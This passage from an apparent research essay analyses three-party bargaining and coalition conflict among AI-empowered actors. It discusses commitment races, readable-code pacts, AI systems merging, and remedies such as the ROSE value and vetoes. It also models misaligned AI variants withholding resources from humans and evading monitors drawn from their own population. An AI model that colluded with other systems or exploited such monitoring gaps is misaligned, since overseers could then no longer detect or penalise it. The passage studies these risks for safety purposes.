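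Winning the prize would probably also make the victor stronger. A captured data centre can run the victor's own systems, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that advanced systems will improve themselves if they can. In Jordan's pillage games, a prize that adds enough strength makes the core non-empty, but only because one actor can then keep everything. A prize that brings overwhelming dominance is therefore more likely to lead to a single winner than to an endless cycle of coalitions, and the danger is then a race to be first.

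### Whether AI makes attacks surer or cheaper

Among three equal actors, a pair gains by attacking only if it can expect more than two thirds of the prize after its losses. AI could raise or lower both the pair's chance of victory and its losses.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect cyberattack to have the advantage when both sides invest little, though defence may gain as investment grows. Suppose a system has ten flaws, any one of which lets an attacker in. If attacker and defender each find one flaw at random, the attacker gets in nine times out of ten, because the defender has patched the same flaw only one time in ten. If each finds nine, the attacker still gets in nine times out of ten, failing only when both have missed the same flaw. The defender can be sure of keeping the attacker out only by finding all ten. AI might therefore favour attackers for a long time and then quite suddenly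 favour defenders.

The losses from fighting could also rise or fall. Clifton warns that failed bargains may do far more damage as the parties become more capable. Heavier losses would make a war worse, but they would also make attacking less profitable for a coalition. But an AI system with copies in many places might lose little, and a cyberattack could capture a data centre intact.

If each of three nuclear powers can retaliate after an attack, no pair can seize the third's share without losing far more than a third of the prize, so an equal division is stable. If AI lets any pair disarm the third before it can retaliate, the core may be empty. Pairs could do this if their combined capabilities were good enough, even if no state had a superintelligence ahead of everyone else's. If only one state can disarm the others, it may dominate them.

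Better information could make matters worse among three actors, although it usually helps two. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities more closely so that both sides agree on who would win. Suppose three equal actors do not know whether outnumbering an opponent will help in a war fought by AI. They think there is a one-in-three chance that two always beat one, and a two-in-three chance that each side is equally likely to win. A pair then expects to win two times in three, so it has no reason to reject an equal division that already gives it two thirds of the prize. If a test shows that the larger side always wins, any pair can take everything. If it shows that the odds are even, each actor alone has a one-in-two chance of beating the other two, which is better than keeping its third. When war does little damage, either result therefore gives some actor a reason to fight rather than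 accept the equal division.

### Commitments among all or only some

AI systems may be able to make promises that people and states cannot. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe agents that read each other's code before they act. The simplest such program cooperates only if its partner's program is identical, so any difference between the two prevents cooperation. A more robust program cooperates one time in a hundred and otherwise simulates its partner and copies what the partner does. Two of these programs always cooperate, even in a game where each would normally do better by cheating.

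Three AI systems could use the same idea to protect an equal division. Each runs a program that respects the division as long as the other two run the same program, and otherwise helps the other loyal actor attack the defector. If C alone changes its program, A and B defeat it. But if A and B change theirs together, only C is left to punish them, and C loses. Readable code can therefore deter a lone defector, but it can't deter a pair unless the programs are also impossible to change.

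A and B could also use readable code to attack C together, with each promising to fight C and then hand over half of the winnings if the other runs the same program. Fear of betrayal sometimes keeps a weak actor from joining such an alliance, and a reliable promise removes that fear. The technology that could secure a settlement among all three can therefore also make an attacking coalition dependable.

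The outcome depends heavily on who commits first. Clifton describes "commitment races", in which each party hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. With three actors, the race may be to bind a partner. If A and B sign an irrevocable pact first, C can no longer bid for either of them, and they will probably exclude C by threat, which is harsh but peaceful. Violence may be worst when pairs can commit firmly enough to attack but not firmly enough to stop the excluded actor from trying to split them.

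Mohseni argues for building commitment devices while humans can still halt the development of more powerful AI. A device designed later will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The majority game is another reason to start early, because an agreement among everyone is easiest to reach before any two parties have become firm partners.

Some writers expect AI systems to go further and merge. The systems could jointly build a successor whose goals are a fixed compromise between theirs and hand over their resources to it, so that they would not have to trust one another. Sceptics reply that they would still have to bargain over how much weight each system's goals get and, with three systems, over who takes part. A merger of all three leaves nobody to form a rival coalition, but if two can defeat the third with few losses, each can expect more from merging without it. Either merger ends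 the cycle of offers, but the option to merge does not protect the third system unless the other two need its consent.

### Which remedies deal with coalitions

Several proposals for preventing AI conflict would help when there are two parties but do little when there are three. In the table, three equal actors each start with a third of the prize. Unless a proposal changes these terms, any two are certain to beat the third and would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A pair gains by leaving the agreement if it can secure more than the 0.67 its members already hold together.

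| Remedy | What a pair can secure | Does a pair gain by leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | yes |
| A simulated war instead of a real one | 1.00 | yes, by more than before |
| The ROSE value, which gives each actor a third | 0.90 | yes |
| A defence that cuts the pair's chance of winning to 75 percent | 0.65 | no |
| A penalty of 0.12 for each actor that leaves | 0.66 | no |
| An enforced veto for every actor | 0 | no |

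Simulating a war instead of fighting it gives two actors more reason to join forces and shut out a third, because they avoid the losses that might have deterred them. When there are only two actors, avoiding those losses is safe, since neither can use what it saves to recruit an ally.

Giving every party a veto removes the problem completely, but armed actors have a veto only if something physically prevents the others from acting without them. For example, data centres might be built to run only while every party supplies a cryptographic key. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* mentions jointly monitored off-switches as a possible part of an international agreement. Any holder of such a veto could blackmail the others by threatening to shut everything down unless it received a larger share. The parties might also fail to agree at all, as language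 models often did when Ali's experiments required unanimity.

Penalties need an enforcer that the coalition cannot absorb. Mohseni models a population of AI systems in which misaligned variants keep resources that aligned ones would leave to humans. Suppose that aligned systems leave 20 percent, and that monitors catch 60 percent of violators and confiscate half of what they have. The expected penalty is 30 percent, which is more than the 20 percent a violator gains. If the monitors come from the same population, however, the chance of detection falls as violators become more common. Once more than a third of the systems are violators, the expected penalty is less than the gain, and violators take over. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. That may be impossible in a contest among the strongest actors in the world, because no outsider can penalize a winning coalition.

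Stronger defence works without an enforcer, but it has to hold against coalitions as well as single attackers. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, faster defence helps more AI systems survive, and larger groups need better protection because a smaller expected gain can tempt a bare majority to attack. A partial improvement in defence can also backfire if it reassures a weak ally that its partner can't attack it later.

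Treutlein recommends further study of the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, a bargaining rule designed to resist threats. For each possible order of the actors, the rule lets each actor claim what it can add to the total, after giving those later in the order just enough to agree. It then averages the results over all the orders. No actor gets less than it could guarantee itself alone. An earlier version of the rule lacked this property when there were more than two actors.

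Many bargaining rules start from what would happen if both sides carried out their threats. If such a rule splits the gains over that outcome equally, a costless device that could destroy 0.2 of B's payoff moves 0.1 of the prize from B to A. Under the ROSE value, the device moves nothing, so A has no reason to build it. But A can still gain from a threat that harms B only when B refuses a particular demand.

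The ROSE value protects individual actors but does not guarantee pairs the same protection. It divides the whole prize and gives identical actors equal shares, so three equal actors get a third each, and any two can do better by seizing the whole prize. No rule can satisfy every pair when the core is empty. Ignoring threats may even remove a safeguard, since an equal division sometimes lasts only because an actor cut out by the other two could credibly threaten to destroy part of the prize.

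Ray and Vohra's extension of Nash bargaining does address coalitions, because it requires any group that leaves to divide its winnings by the same rule. In the example from the table, it gives two actors 0.45 each and the third 0.10. People might abandon such a rule when offered more, but developers could perhaps build it into AI systems as one of the compatible features that Torges proposes. They would then have to verify that nobody had removed it, because the developer of the system that gets 0.10 and the developer of one that gets 0.45 could both gain by removing it.
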